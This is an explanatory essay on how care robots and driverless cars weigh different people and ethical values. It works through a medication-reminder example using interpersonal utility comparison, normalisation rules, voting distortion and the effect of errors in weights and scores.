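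Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that maximin compares levels of wellbeing, meaning who is worse off, while utilitarianism compares gains and losses. The extra point for the daughter raises her score for Remind from 5 to 6, so maximin switches from Report to Remind. Harsanyi adds that anyone who has cardinal scales and can compare levels can also compare gains. For example, if the resident at 3 is as well off as her daughter at 2, and the resident at 8 is as well off as her daughter at 9, then five of the resident's points are worth seven of her daughter's.

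### The weight and the unit are one number

Halving the daughter's unit, so that her scores become 4.5, 2.5 and 1, has the same effect as halving her stakeholder weight from 0.2 to 0.1. Either way, Report scores 4.4 + 0.9 and Remind scores 4.8 + 0.5, so they tie at 5.3. If $c_i$ is how much one of person $i$'s points is worth on a common scale, and $u_i(a)$ is her total for action $a$, the robot's score is

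$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i\, u_i(a)$$

and only the product $w_i c_i$ affects the choice. A weight of 0.2 could therefore reflect how much the daughter matters or how large her points are, and nobody can tell which from the robot's behaviour. The Brahmin's factor of ten is a claim about the unit, but a robot that accepted it would act exactly like one that gave him ten times the weight.

In the medication example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the robot reports if one of the daughter's points is worth more than half of one of her mother's, and reminds if it is worth less. It can reject Log without comparing the two women's points, because both women score Remind higher.

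### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi's reply to Robbins starts from everyday life. Someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy it most, and usually reaches an answer. This would be easy if everyone had the same tastes. Since they don't, Harsanyi suggests imagining the other person's circumstances together with her psychology:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is person $i$'s circumstances, $R_i$ is everything in her genes, upbringing and experience that shapes what she enjoys, and $V$ is the psychological laws that determine her utility from $A_i$ and $R_i$. These laws are the same for everyone. To compare the two women, a nurse would imagine being a resident who has always hated people checking on her, and then being a daughter who lies awake worrying.

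Nobody knows the true form of $V$, so the nurse has to use her own estimate. Harsanyi accepts that such estimates will sometimes be badly wrong, especially across cultures, but argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also accepts that the method may fail altogether in some cases. If a group claims to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that does not move him, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

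The economist Kenneth Arrow described similar judgements, which he called extended sympathy. The nurse might judge that it is better to be the resident after a report than the daughter after a missed dose. But Arrow treated $V$ as ordinal, so his version only allows comparisons of wellbeing levels. The robot couldn't work out from the nurse's judgement whether moving from Remind to Report helps the daughter more than it hurts her mother. For that, it would also need the nurse's preferences between gambles over whose life she would lead, as in Harsanyi's version.

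Two nurses could also imagine both lives carefully and still disagree. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same preferences between such lives. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that this is false on any ordinary understanding of what makes preferences rational and informed. Someone then has to combine the nurses' rankings. Greaves and Lederman show in a companion paper that this brings back a problem Arrow found in voting, so the ranking of two lives may depend on what people think of a third.

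They mainly criticize the theory that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers, and they think imagined preferences can't rescue it. The theory would have to override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or connect preferences to wellbeing in a way they find deeply unattractive. Other theories offer more basis for comparing people. Someone who equates wellbeing with pleasure can look for similar brain states, and someone who equates it with things like health and friendship can look at people's circumstances. A care robot that scores health avoids this objection, though its designer has to defend choosing to score health.

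### Setting everyone's best and worst equal

Another way to compare people's wellbeing uses only their preferences. Under the zero-one rule, everyone gets 1 for the outcome she ranks highest and 0 for the one she ranks lowest, and her preferences among gambles set the values in between. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that anyone who equates wellbeing with satisfied preferences has to accept this rule. He reasons that a person at the top of her ranking has everything she prefers, so nobody's preferences could be better satisfied, and that a person at the bottom has no satisfaction to compare. The scale covers everything she has conceived of, not just the options in front of her.

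Hausman thinks the results are unacceptable because people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than people with modest dreams in the same circumstances. If the resident's idea of a perfect life is a quiet week with her books, that week gives her a score of 1. The same week might give her daughter, who dreams of winning the lottery, a score of 0.4. Hausman concludes that wellbeing can't consist of satisfied preferences, but not that comparisons are impossible in general.

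Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, imagines John, who is depressed despite having the option he would choose over any other, and someone else who has his own best option and is happy. The zero-one rule makes them equally well off. A defender might say that nobody's best option could leave him depressed, but this relies on a claim about John's feelings, which using choices was supposed to make unnecessary. Weintraub, replying to Hausman in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that he fails to prove that the zero-one rule is the only option. She adds that his standard for rejecting a theory of wellbeing would also undermine other plausible theories.

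### Giving each person an equal say

A designer can also rescale people's scores for the sake of fairness, without claiming that the results measure who is better off. Range normalisation gives each person's worst available total a 0 and her best a 1:

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Normalisation turns the resident's totals of 5.5, 6 and 5.75 into 0, 1 and 0.5, and her daughter's 9, 5 and 2 into 1, 0.43 and 0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Report scores 0.2 and Remind 0.886, so the robot now reminds the resident. Before weighting, the half-point gap between the resident's best and worst actions now counts as much as her daughter's seven-point gap.

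Range normalisation ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose the daughter rates five of ten options as perfect (10) and five as disastrous (0), while her mother rates one 10, one 0 and the rest 5. Their ranges are equal, but the daughter has strong views about far more of the options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a moral version of this problem. A woman is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can be, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

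Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which uses the spread of all the scores:

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \bar u_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average of person $i$'s scores and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores, the square root of their variance. In the example with ten options, one of the daughter's points would count about 0.45 times as much as one of her mother's.

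Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that variance normalisation gives each person equal influence. Someone who gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice. If each person's scores are plotted as a point, with one axis per option, their influence can be measured by the distance from that point to the nearest set of equal scores. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. Measuring the distance differently leads to other rules, including range normalisation. But when they define influence as the expected benefit of having slightly more say, they again get variance normalisation. They developed the method mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and their paper considers the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Fairness is easier to defend as an aim when the parties are a mother and her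 daughter, but it doesn't establish how much either of them stands to gain.

### Options that the robot thinks up

A new option can change these results even if the robot never chooses it. Suppose the robot adds a fourth action, locking the resident in her room, with a total of 1 for her and 4 for her daughter. Both women prefer Remind, so no positive weights would select the new action.

| | Report | Remind | Log | Lock in |
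|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | **6.2** | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Range, three actions | 0.2 | **0.886** | 0.4 | |
| Range, four actions | **0.92** | 0.886 | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Variance, three actions | −0.72 | **0.96** | −0.23 | |
| Variance, four actions | **0.68** | 0.56 | 0.22 | −1.46 |

Under both methods, the robot goes back to reporting her. The resident's totals now run from 1 to 6, so the half-point gap between Report and Remind has shrunk to a tenth of her range, while her daughter's range is unchanged.

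A robot that plans for itself writes its own list of options, whereas a voter usually gets a fixed list of candidates. If the robot's planner sometimes suggests something terrible, that can change which of the sensible actions wins. An engineer comparing two days' records would find that the robot chose differently even though the scores for Report and Remind were the same. The order of the program's steps also matters. The robot reminds the resident if a constraint against locking people in removes that action before normalisation, but reports her if the constraint applies afterwards.

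The result of variance normalisation also depends on how finely the robot divides its options. With the four actions above, the standard deviation of the daughter's scores is about 1.2 times that of her mother's. If the robot can message any of 23 care workers and lists each message as a separate action with the same scores as Report, the ratio rises to just over 2, and the robot chooses Remind. These duplicates would have no effect under range normalisation.

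People can exploit these effects. With range normalisation and four actions, the resident can get the reminder she wants by understating how much she minds being locked in. If she scores being locked in at 3 instead of 1, Report's score falls to 0.867 and Remind wins. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, unless one party dictates the result, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying and affected by irrelevant options.

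Normalising each decision separately can also make a robot's choices form a cycle. Suppose the resident has a son who ranks Log first, Report second and Remind last, and that all three people have equal weights. When only two actions are available, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the majority wins. Remind beats Log, Log beats Report, and Report beats Remind. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of this kind can produce such cycles. They prefer to normalise once, over all the decisions that might come up, which also lets a decision matter more to one person than to another.

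If the resident's totals run from 1 to 9 over everything the robot might do in a year, and her daughter's from 2 to 9, each of the daughter's points counts for 8/7 of one of her mother's. The robot then reports the resident whether or not locking her in is one of today's options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their method is hard to use, because people rarely know how an option compares with all the others they might face. They can accept this because they are defining the correct choice, not designing a procedure for making it. A robot's designer does need a procedure, and would have to choose a representative set of decisions and defend that choice.

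### When the robot has only rankings

Rankings are easier to collect than scores, and Reichert and colleagues' robot simply adds up ranks. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of what this can cost, called distortion, in 2006. For a chosen action $a$ and a set of rankings $\sigma$, it is

$$\max_{u \text{ consistent with } \sigma}\; \frac{\max_b \sum_i u_i(b)}{\sum_i u_i(a)}$$

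Distortion is the largest factor by which the best action's total wellbeing could exceed that of the chosen action. With a distortion of 4, the robot might achieve only a quarter of the wellbeing it could have.

Suppose the robot has only the two women's rankings and gives them equal weight. The resident ranks Remind above Log and Log above Report, while her daughter ranks Report above Remind and Remind above Log. Researchers usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. In the worst case for choosing Remind, the resident doesn't care what the robot does, so each action has a utility of 1/3 for her, and her daughter cares only about Report. Report would then total 4/3 and Remind 1/3, giving Remind a distortion of 4. This case resembles the actual scores, in which the resident is nearly indifferent and her daughter isn't. Report also has a distortion of 4, and Log's is unlimited.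 Tossing a coin to choose between Report and Remind reduces the distortion to 1.6.

In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) searched for the rules with the smallest distortion over all possible rankings. They studied scoring rules, which give an action points based on its place in each person's ranking. An ordinary scoring rule picks the action with the most points, and a randomised one gives each action a chance proportional to its points.

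| Number of actions | Best ordinary scoring rule | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower limit for any randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.870 | 1.835 |
| 4 | 8.333 | 2.188 | 2.092 |
| 5 | 11.418 | 2.474 | 2.303 |

As the number of actions $m$ grows, the distortion of the best randomised rules grows like $\sqrt{m}$, compared with $m^2$ for the best rules without randomness. Randomising therefore protects against the worst cases, but a care home may not want a lottery to decide whether its robot reports someone.

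A robot that chooses among its options as it thinks of them can do worse still. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) considers rules that must decide, as each option arrives, whether to keep the current choice or switch. If the options come in the worst possible order, any rule without randomness has a distortion of at least $\tfrac{2}{3}m(n - \tfrac{1}{2})$ for $m$ options and $n$ people. With ten options and eight people, the distortion is at least 50. A robot can avoid this particular problem by finishing its list before it chooses.

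Other assumptions give better results. One branch of this research treats people and options as points in space and assumes that a person's loss is her distance from the chosen option. For randomised rules that use full rankings, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) puts the best achievable distortion between 2.11264 and about 2.5, however many options there are. Alipour (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assumes, much as the logit model does, that people make more inconsistent choices when they are nearly indifferent, so the share who prefer one option to another indicates how much they care. Under this assumption, a Borda count has a distortion of at most

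$$\beta\,\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is higher when people rank more consistently. At $\beta = 3$ the limit is about 3.3, even with hundreds of options. This probably helps little in a household, where two people's rankings give the robot almost no sample to work with.

These results all assume some way of comparing people, so none of them answers Robbins's objection. Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 is one such comparison. Sen had suggested a similar rule to show that the zero-one rule was not the only even-handed one. Assuming that equal distances mean equal losses is also a comparison. Distortion measures what a robot loses by not having people's scores, but only once someone has decided how to convert one person's scores into another's.

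### What evidence can settle

A robot may not need an exact conversion rate. Sen pointed out that someone can judge that Rome's burning reduced the Romans' total wellbeing, even if Nero enjoyed it, without knowing exactly how to compare Nero's wellbeing with anyone else's. He called this partial comparability. One action ranks above another if its total is higher at every plausible conversion rate. If one of the daughter's points is worth between 0.6 and 1.5 of her mother's, Report ranks first at every rate in that range. If the range is 0.3 to 1.5, the robot can still rule out Log, but it should ask someone to choose between Report and Remind.

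Rough evidence is often enough to compare two people's wellbeing when the difference is large. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. His loss is plainly much smaller than the child's expected gain. The medication example is harder, because the evidence has to show whether a ratio is above or below a half.

Health economists put illnesses on a numerical scale using methods such as the time trade-off, in which they ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. Someone who answers eight gives the condition a value of 0.8. This value shows how one person compares her own possible lives. Quality-adjusted life years count a year of full health equally for everyone, which is a convention about fairness, much like the zero-one rule. An interview can't establish that a healthy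 year is worth as much to a woman of 85 as to her daughter of 55.

Pain scales have a similar limit. The top of the scale is often "the worst pain imaginable", and a patient who has had kidney stones may imagine something worse than one who hasn't. Her 6 could describe more pain than the other patient's 8. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and proposes measuring happiness in just-perceivable increments, the smallest changes a person can notice. This would give everyone a unit that doesn't depend on imagination. But it assumes that a barely noticeable change matters equally to everyone, so a person who notices finer differences would count for more.

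Researchers can check some of these reports against physiological data. If the daughter's sleep and heart rate hardly change when her mother misses a dose, a wellbeing score of 2 for Log is probably too low. Sevilla hopes scientists could also compare people's attitudes towards their lives by comparing their brains, which would work if the same kind of brain state always goes with the same attitude. That would answer Robbins's point that nobody can look into another mind. However, Sevilla leaves open whether a person has a single overall attitude to her life or only separate feelings about its parts.

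In the meantime, a care home could define the points by events that both women might experience. If a night of lost sleep takes two points off either woman's score, staff can ask each woman how much she would give up to avoid one and observe how she copes the next day. This would make the unit less arbitrary for wellbeing. It would help less with the resident's total, half of which comes from autonomy and dignity, because a designer can't work out how bad it is to override her decision by counting lost nights. Even if the evidence showed that the two women's points were worth the same, the care home would still have to decide whether the daughter's relief should count a quarter as much as her mother's interests.

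## How much does the chosen action depend on the weights?

In the medication example, the robot reports the resident whether the daughter's weight is 0.2 or 0.15, so a care home may not have to decide between those two values. At 0.1 the robot would remind the resident instead, so the choice changes somewhere between 0.1 and 0.15. Whether the exact weight is worth debating depends on how close the plausible weights are to that switching point, and on how much anyone would lose if the robot chose the wrong action.

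### Finding a switching point

Suppose one action is better for the daughter by $g_D$ points and another is better for the resident by $g_R$ points. If the resident's stakeholder weight is $w$ and her daughter's is $1 - w$, the actions tie when $w\,g_R = (1-w)\,g_D$, so the switching point is

$$w^* = \frac{g_D}{g_D + g_R}$$

Report is 4 points better than Remind for the daughter, and Remind is half a point better for the resident. The robot therefore reports when the resident's weight is below 4 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.889, and reminds when it is above that. The robot never chooses Log, whatever the weights, because Remind has a higher total for both women.

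Value weights have switching points too. For the resident alone, let $x$ be the combined weight of autonomy and dignity, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between wellbeing and safety. Her totals are 8.5 − 6$x$ for Report, 6 for Remind and 3 + 5.5$x$ for Log. Report scores highest when $x$ is below 0.417, Log when it is above 0.545, and Remind only in between, which is 13% of the range. A designer who chose equal weights as a neutral default would set $x$ to 0.5 and get Remind, even though another action scores higher at most values of $x$.

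Each switching point also depends on the other weights. When the daughter's wellbeing counts as well, the resident's stakeholder weight has these switching points:

| $x$ | Report | Remind | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | at every weight | never | never |
| 0.5 | below 0.889 | above 0.889 | never |
| 0.6 | below 0.784 | 0.784 to 0.909 | above 0.909 |
| 0.7 | below 0.702 | 0.702 to 0.779 | above 0.779 |

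With the resident's weight fixed at 0.8, the robot reports her in the first two rows, reminds her in the third and logs the missed dose in the fourth. A designer who varied only the stakeholder weight and kept $x$ at 0.5 would never find out that the robot could choose Log.

### Drawing weights at random

Four value weights can be combined in too many ways to test every combination. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes a standard way to test a large sample of them. A computer draws many random sets of weights, each adding up to 1, and ranks the options with each set. It then counts how often each option takes each place in the ranking and how often each option beats each of the others. If someone has already said she prefers one option to another, the computer draws only weights that rank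 those two options in that order.

For the resident's four values, with every set of weights equally likely, the results are:

| | First place | Last place | Average weights when it comes first (wellbeing, safety, autonomy, dignity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 38% | 53% | 0.35, 0.38, 0.12, 0.14 |
| Remind | 19% | 0% | 0.30, 0.22, 0.22, 0.26 |
| Log | 43% | 47% | 0.14, 0.14, 0.37, 0.34 |

Remind comes first least often, but it never comes last. It beats Report with 62% of the weight sets and Log with 57%. A care home that looked only at how often each action comes first would drop Remind, the only action that beats each of the others with most of the weight sets.

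The last column gives what *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) calls the central weight vector, which describes a typical person who would put that action first. Staff could show the resident these three profiles and ask which is most like her. If she says only that she would rather the robot logged a missed dose than reported it, that rules out 47% of the weight sets. Log then comes first in 81% of the remaining sets and Remind in 19%. If the daughter's wellbeing also counts, with a stakeholder weight of 0.2, and nobody has stated a preference, Report comes first in 62% of the sets, Log in 24% and Remind in 14%.

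These percentages depend on how the computer draws the weights, and none of them is the probability that an action is right. Remind won 13% of the range when only $x$ varied, but it wins 19% of the random sets when all four weights vary, because those sets seldom put nearly all the weight on one pair of values. Arcidiacono and colleagues object to the usual assumption that all sampled weights are equally probable. They propose finding a reference set that fits a person's stated preferences and giving less probability to sets further from it. The percentages then describe that person's opinions better, but they still don't measure whether those opinions are correct.

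### Evidence that weights hardly matter

A long line of research in psychology suggests that designers needn't worry much about weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, though Dawes could compare only 23 of the 111 students. Putting the three predictors on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Weights fitted to half the students and tested on the other half gave 0.38, and random positive weights averaged 0.39.

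Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that changing the weights makes little difference to the predictions when the weights are near their best values. He concludes that people should choose the right variables and then add them up. Harford (2026) defends the argument in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retelling Dawes's finding that couples' happiness can be predicted from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

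The mathematics explains both the result and its limits. Take two values with the same spread of scores and a correlation of $r$ across the options. If the correct weight on one of them is $v$, the correlation between the correct totals and totals with equal weights is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2\,[1 - 2(1-r)\,v(1-v)]}}$$

Suppose one value should count three times as much as the other, so $v$ is 0.75. Equal weights then give totals that correlate 0.96 with the correct ones if $r$ is 0.5, 0.89 if $r$ is 0, and 0.36 if $r$ is −0.93. When the values are positively correlated, an option that scores well on one usually scores well on the other, so shifting weight between them hardly alters the order. Dawes says the result holds as long as the correlations aren't negative.

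In the medication example, the resident's wellbeing and safety scores both fall from Report to Log, so Report has the highest combined score on those two values however the weight is divided between them. But the average of wellbeing and safety has a correlation of −0.99 with the average of autonomy and dignity, and the split of weight between the two pairs decides which action wins.

Dawes could also check his predictions against the professors' ratings, so he would have found out if equal weights had predicted them badly. A care home cannot learn from any later observation how much weight dignity should have had.

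### Choices in which values conflict

An ethical dilemma usually has the negative correlations that Dawes excluded. McClelland (1978) explains why in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Dominated options can be rejected without weights. If one of the remaining options does better than another on one value, it must do worse on some other value. McClelland estimates that in typical choices with two values, the correlation between the values across the remaining options is between about −0.7 and −1.

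Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver. Seaver compared 1,000 options on five values, with correct weights in the ratio 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Totals with equal weights had a correlation of 0.752 with the correct totals for all the options, but only 0.514 for the 100 that were not dominated. With weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are far from the correct ratios but in the right order, the correlations were 0.970 and 0.959 respectively.

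Two sets of weights can produce highly correlated totals and still lead to different choices. Stillwell and Edwards give an example with four cars in which totals with equal weights have a correlation of 0.90 with the buyer's true totals, but equal weights pick a different car, which is worth 17.3% less to the buyer. A robot carries out only the top action, so ranking the others well does not make up for a worse choice.

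Changing the weights also changed which car came first in a comparison of real cars. In *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (1976), Newman reanalysed the Automobile Club of Southern California's scores for 24 cars on 11 features. The Club's weights ranged from 20 for fuel economy to 3 for a small turning circle. A Volvo came first under these weights with 68 points, and a BMW scored 59. With equal weights, the BMW beat the Volvo by 87 to 86. McClelland notes that the Volvo came first again when the weights were based only on the Club's order of importance.

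Both sides have used one case as evidence. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted ammunition that was better at stopping an attacker, and critics feared that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the two researchers suggested equal ones, and the city adopted a bullet that was both more effective and less injurious than its old one. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. But beating the old bullet on both counts didn't require any particular weights, whereas choosing among the best new ones did. McClelland calculates that only three bullets could ever win a weighted sum of stopping power and avoiding injury:

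| Weight on stopping power | Winning bullet |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Least injurious, least effective |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | In between |
| Above 0.54 | Most effective, most injurious |

Equal weights are only 0.04 from a point where the chosen action changes here. A reasonable compromise can lose whatever the weights if its score lies below the straight line between two more extreme options. Dawes counts eight bullets that no other bullet dominated, but five of them couldn't win with any weights for this reason.

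### How much a wrong weight costs

Counting changed choices doesn't show how much the changes matter. McClelland proposes a test for this. List the options that aren't dominated and the weights that might be correct, find the best option for each set of weights, and then work out how much is lost if the decision maker uses a different set. For the resident alone, the losses in points are:

| Correct $x$ | Robot uses 0.3 and reports | Robot uses 0.5 and reminds | Robot uses 0.7 and logs |
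|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0 |

Equal weights never lose more than 0.85 points, while getting the order of the two pairs wrong loses more than 2. McClelland reaches a similar conclusion for a larger set of options on a smooth curve. If the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights achieve 90% of the best total and reversed weights only about 60%. Estimating the smaller weight anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4 achieves at least 95%. These percentages depend on where each scale has its zero, and adding 10 to every score would bring them all closer to 100%. Points lost are therefore a safer measure for a robot.

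This partly justifies using rough weights. A care home that knows which values matter more to the resident can be imprecise about the rest without losing much overall, but the people affected can each lose much more or less than the overall figure. At the switching point of 0.889, for example, Report and Remind have the same final score, but reporting leaves the resident half a point worse off and her daughter 4 points better off than reminding does.

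### The list of values as a hidden weight

A designer can move the robot across a switching point without changing any weight, just by rewriting the list of values. Suppose the values have equal weights. The resident's wellbeing and safety mostly measure the same harm, so the designer could merge them into one value called health. Autonomy and dignity would then make up two-thirds of her total instead of half, and the robot would log the missed dose. The designer could instead split safety into protection from illness and protection from falls, because missing the medicine could lead to either, and give both the old safety scores. Autonomy and dignity would then make up only two-fifths of the total.

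| Values with equal weights | $x$ | Report | Remind | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, autonomy, dignity | 0.67 | 4.5 | 6 | **6.67** |
| Wellbeing, safety, autonomy, dignity | 0.5 | 5.5 | **6** | 5.75 |
| Wellbeing, illness, falls, autonomy, dignity | 0.4 | **6.2** | 6 | 5.2 |

When only the resident counts, the three lists lead to three different actions. If her daughter also counts, at 0.2, the first list leads to Remind and the other two lead to Report.

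The Denver case had the same problem. Dawes mentions that Hammond and Adelman gave equal weights to stopping power, the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders. The experts' ratings for the last two were almost identical, so avoiding injury in effect had two-thirds of the weight and stopping power had one-third. On McClelland's scales, the choice switches from the middle bullet to the least injurious one when stopping power has exactly that weight.

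Dennis and Fisher found overlapping values in ETHAN, a program that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. It treats avoiding collisions with people and avoiding collisions with aircraft as separate principles, though both concern safety. The overlap does no harm in ETHAN because the program ranks violations instead of adding them up. A weighted sum with equal weights would count safety twice.

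Two values can have similar scores and still be separate benefits. A medicine might make the resident feel better today and also lower her risk of a stroke, and both benefits count even if every action that secures one secures the other. To check for double counting, the designer can imagine that one score changes while the other stays fixed. If nobody would care, the designer has counted one thing twice. If someone would, both values belong on the list, and the designer can keep health from getting too much weight by setting one weight for health as a whole and dividing it between them.

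### Errors in the scores

A score can be wrong as well as a weight. If one action leads by $m$ points, an error in a single score can produce a tie only if it is at least

$$\frac{m}{w_i v_k}$$

where $w_i$ and $v_k$ are the stakeholder weight and value weight on that score. In the full medication example, Report leads Remind by 0.4. Each of the resident's scores counts for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of the total, and so does her daughter's one score, so any of them would have to be wrong by 2 points. For the resident alone, Remind leads Log by only 0.25, and a one-point error is enough.

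Usually several scores are slightly wrong at once. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced, as the resident's totals of 5.5, 5.75 and 6 are. Suppose those are the true totals, and that the robot's estimates contain independent errors that follow the normal curve. With four equally weighted scores, errors partly cancel, so the typical error in a total is half the typical error in a score. Smith and Winkler's figures then give:

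| Typical error in each score | Chance that the robot picks the best action | Average overestimate of the action it picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 42% | 1.05 |

A nurse who rates dignity out of 10 could easily be off by one point. With an error of that size, the robot would pick the best action only a little more than half the time, even with perfect weights.

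The last column shows what Smith and Winkler call the optimiser's curse. Even if the estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated, because an overestimate helps an option to come first. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Compared with the truly best option, the winner has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average.

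This overestimate grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 of the typical error with three options and by 1.54 with ten. A robot that invents many possible actions will therefore overestimate its chosen action by more than one that considers only a few, and its designer should trust the winning score less. Errors that raise or lower every total together don't affect the choice, but errors that push scores in opposite directions make the overestimate larger. For example, if the robot wrongly assumes that the resident meant to skip her dose, it will overrate Log for autonomy and underrate Report.

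Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, with uncertain estimates moving further. Suppose a care worker would have expected any action to score about 5. Remind's 5.8 is based on long records, so it keeps nine-tenths of its distance from 5 and becomes 5.72. Report's 6.2 depends on a guess about how the resident would react, so it keeps half and becomes 5.6. The adjustment changes the robot's choice from Report to Remind. Ben-Haim asks where the expectations should come from, and there may be no good answer for a new robot in a new home.

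### A car that mixes ethical principles

Designers can also put weights on ethical principles instead of values. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for a driverless car. Their program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It excludes paths above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one is available. Among the rest, it picks the path with the lowest cost, counting comfort and speed as well as risk. The cost for risk is

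$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where:

- $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone, which a utilitarian would minimise;
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, which measures inequality;
- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1;
- $J_R$ is a discount for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as someone who runs into the road.

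Suppose one path exposes a passenger to a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist to a risk of 0.05, while another exposes both to 0.04, and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths. The average risk is 0.03 on the first path and 0.04 on the second, but the first has an inequality of 0.04 and the second has none. The car takes the second path if $w_E$ is more than a quarter of $w_B$. With equal weights, it takes the second path, where the total risk is higher but shared equally.

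Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights. They compared it with a selfish planner, which protected only its own passengers, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger than the selfish one, while the risk to its own passengers was similar. The harm to other road users in simulated crashes was about the same for these two planners. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test.

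These results show that considering other people's risk changes the outcome, but not how much the outcome depends on the balance between the principles, because the researchers tried only one set of weights. Running the same scenarios with other weights and counting the paths that change would measure this. Geisslinger and colleagues want the public to settle the weights, starting with user studies, and the public could learn from such a count which disagreements about the weights affect what the car does.

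Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. Risks are usually tiny because crashes are unlikely, but $J_M$ ignores probability. If the worst harm is 0.5 on one path and 0.6 on another, $J_M$ differs by 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 1, which would be much larger than the differences in the cyclist example. When $\gamma$ is 10, the difference is only about 0.005. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore acts as another weight. Unless the programmer divides the discount for responsibility by the number of road users, as in $J_B$, a large enough discount in a crowded scene would also reward the car for endangering the person responsible.

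Akay and colleagues compared several sets of weights for their autonomous weapon, and the highest-scoring action changes when force protection has a weight of 0.46. The two formulas that agreed gave it weights of 0.54 and 0.50, both close to that point. Their agreement is weak reassurance, because lowering the second weight by 0.04 would reverse its result.

### Acting near a switching point

A designer can compare the winning action's lead with the likely error in that lead. If each score in the medication example is typically off by one point, the difference between two final scores is typically off by about 0.63. Reporting the resident leads by only 0.4, so the robot has no good reason to do it without first finding out more.

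The obvious step is to ask the resident what she wants and, as Dennis and Fisher add, how strongly she wants it. If she says that she skipped the dose on purpose and would feel humiliated by a report, Report's autonomy score might fall from 2 to 1 and its dignity score from 3 to 1. Its final score would then drop to 5.6, and the robot would remind her instead.

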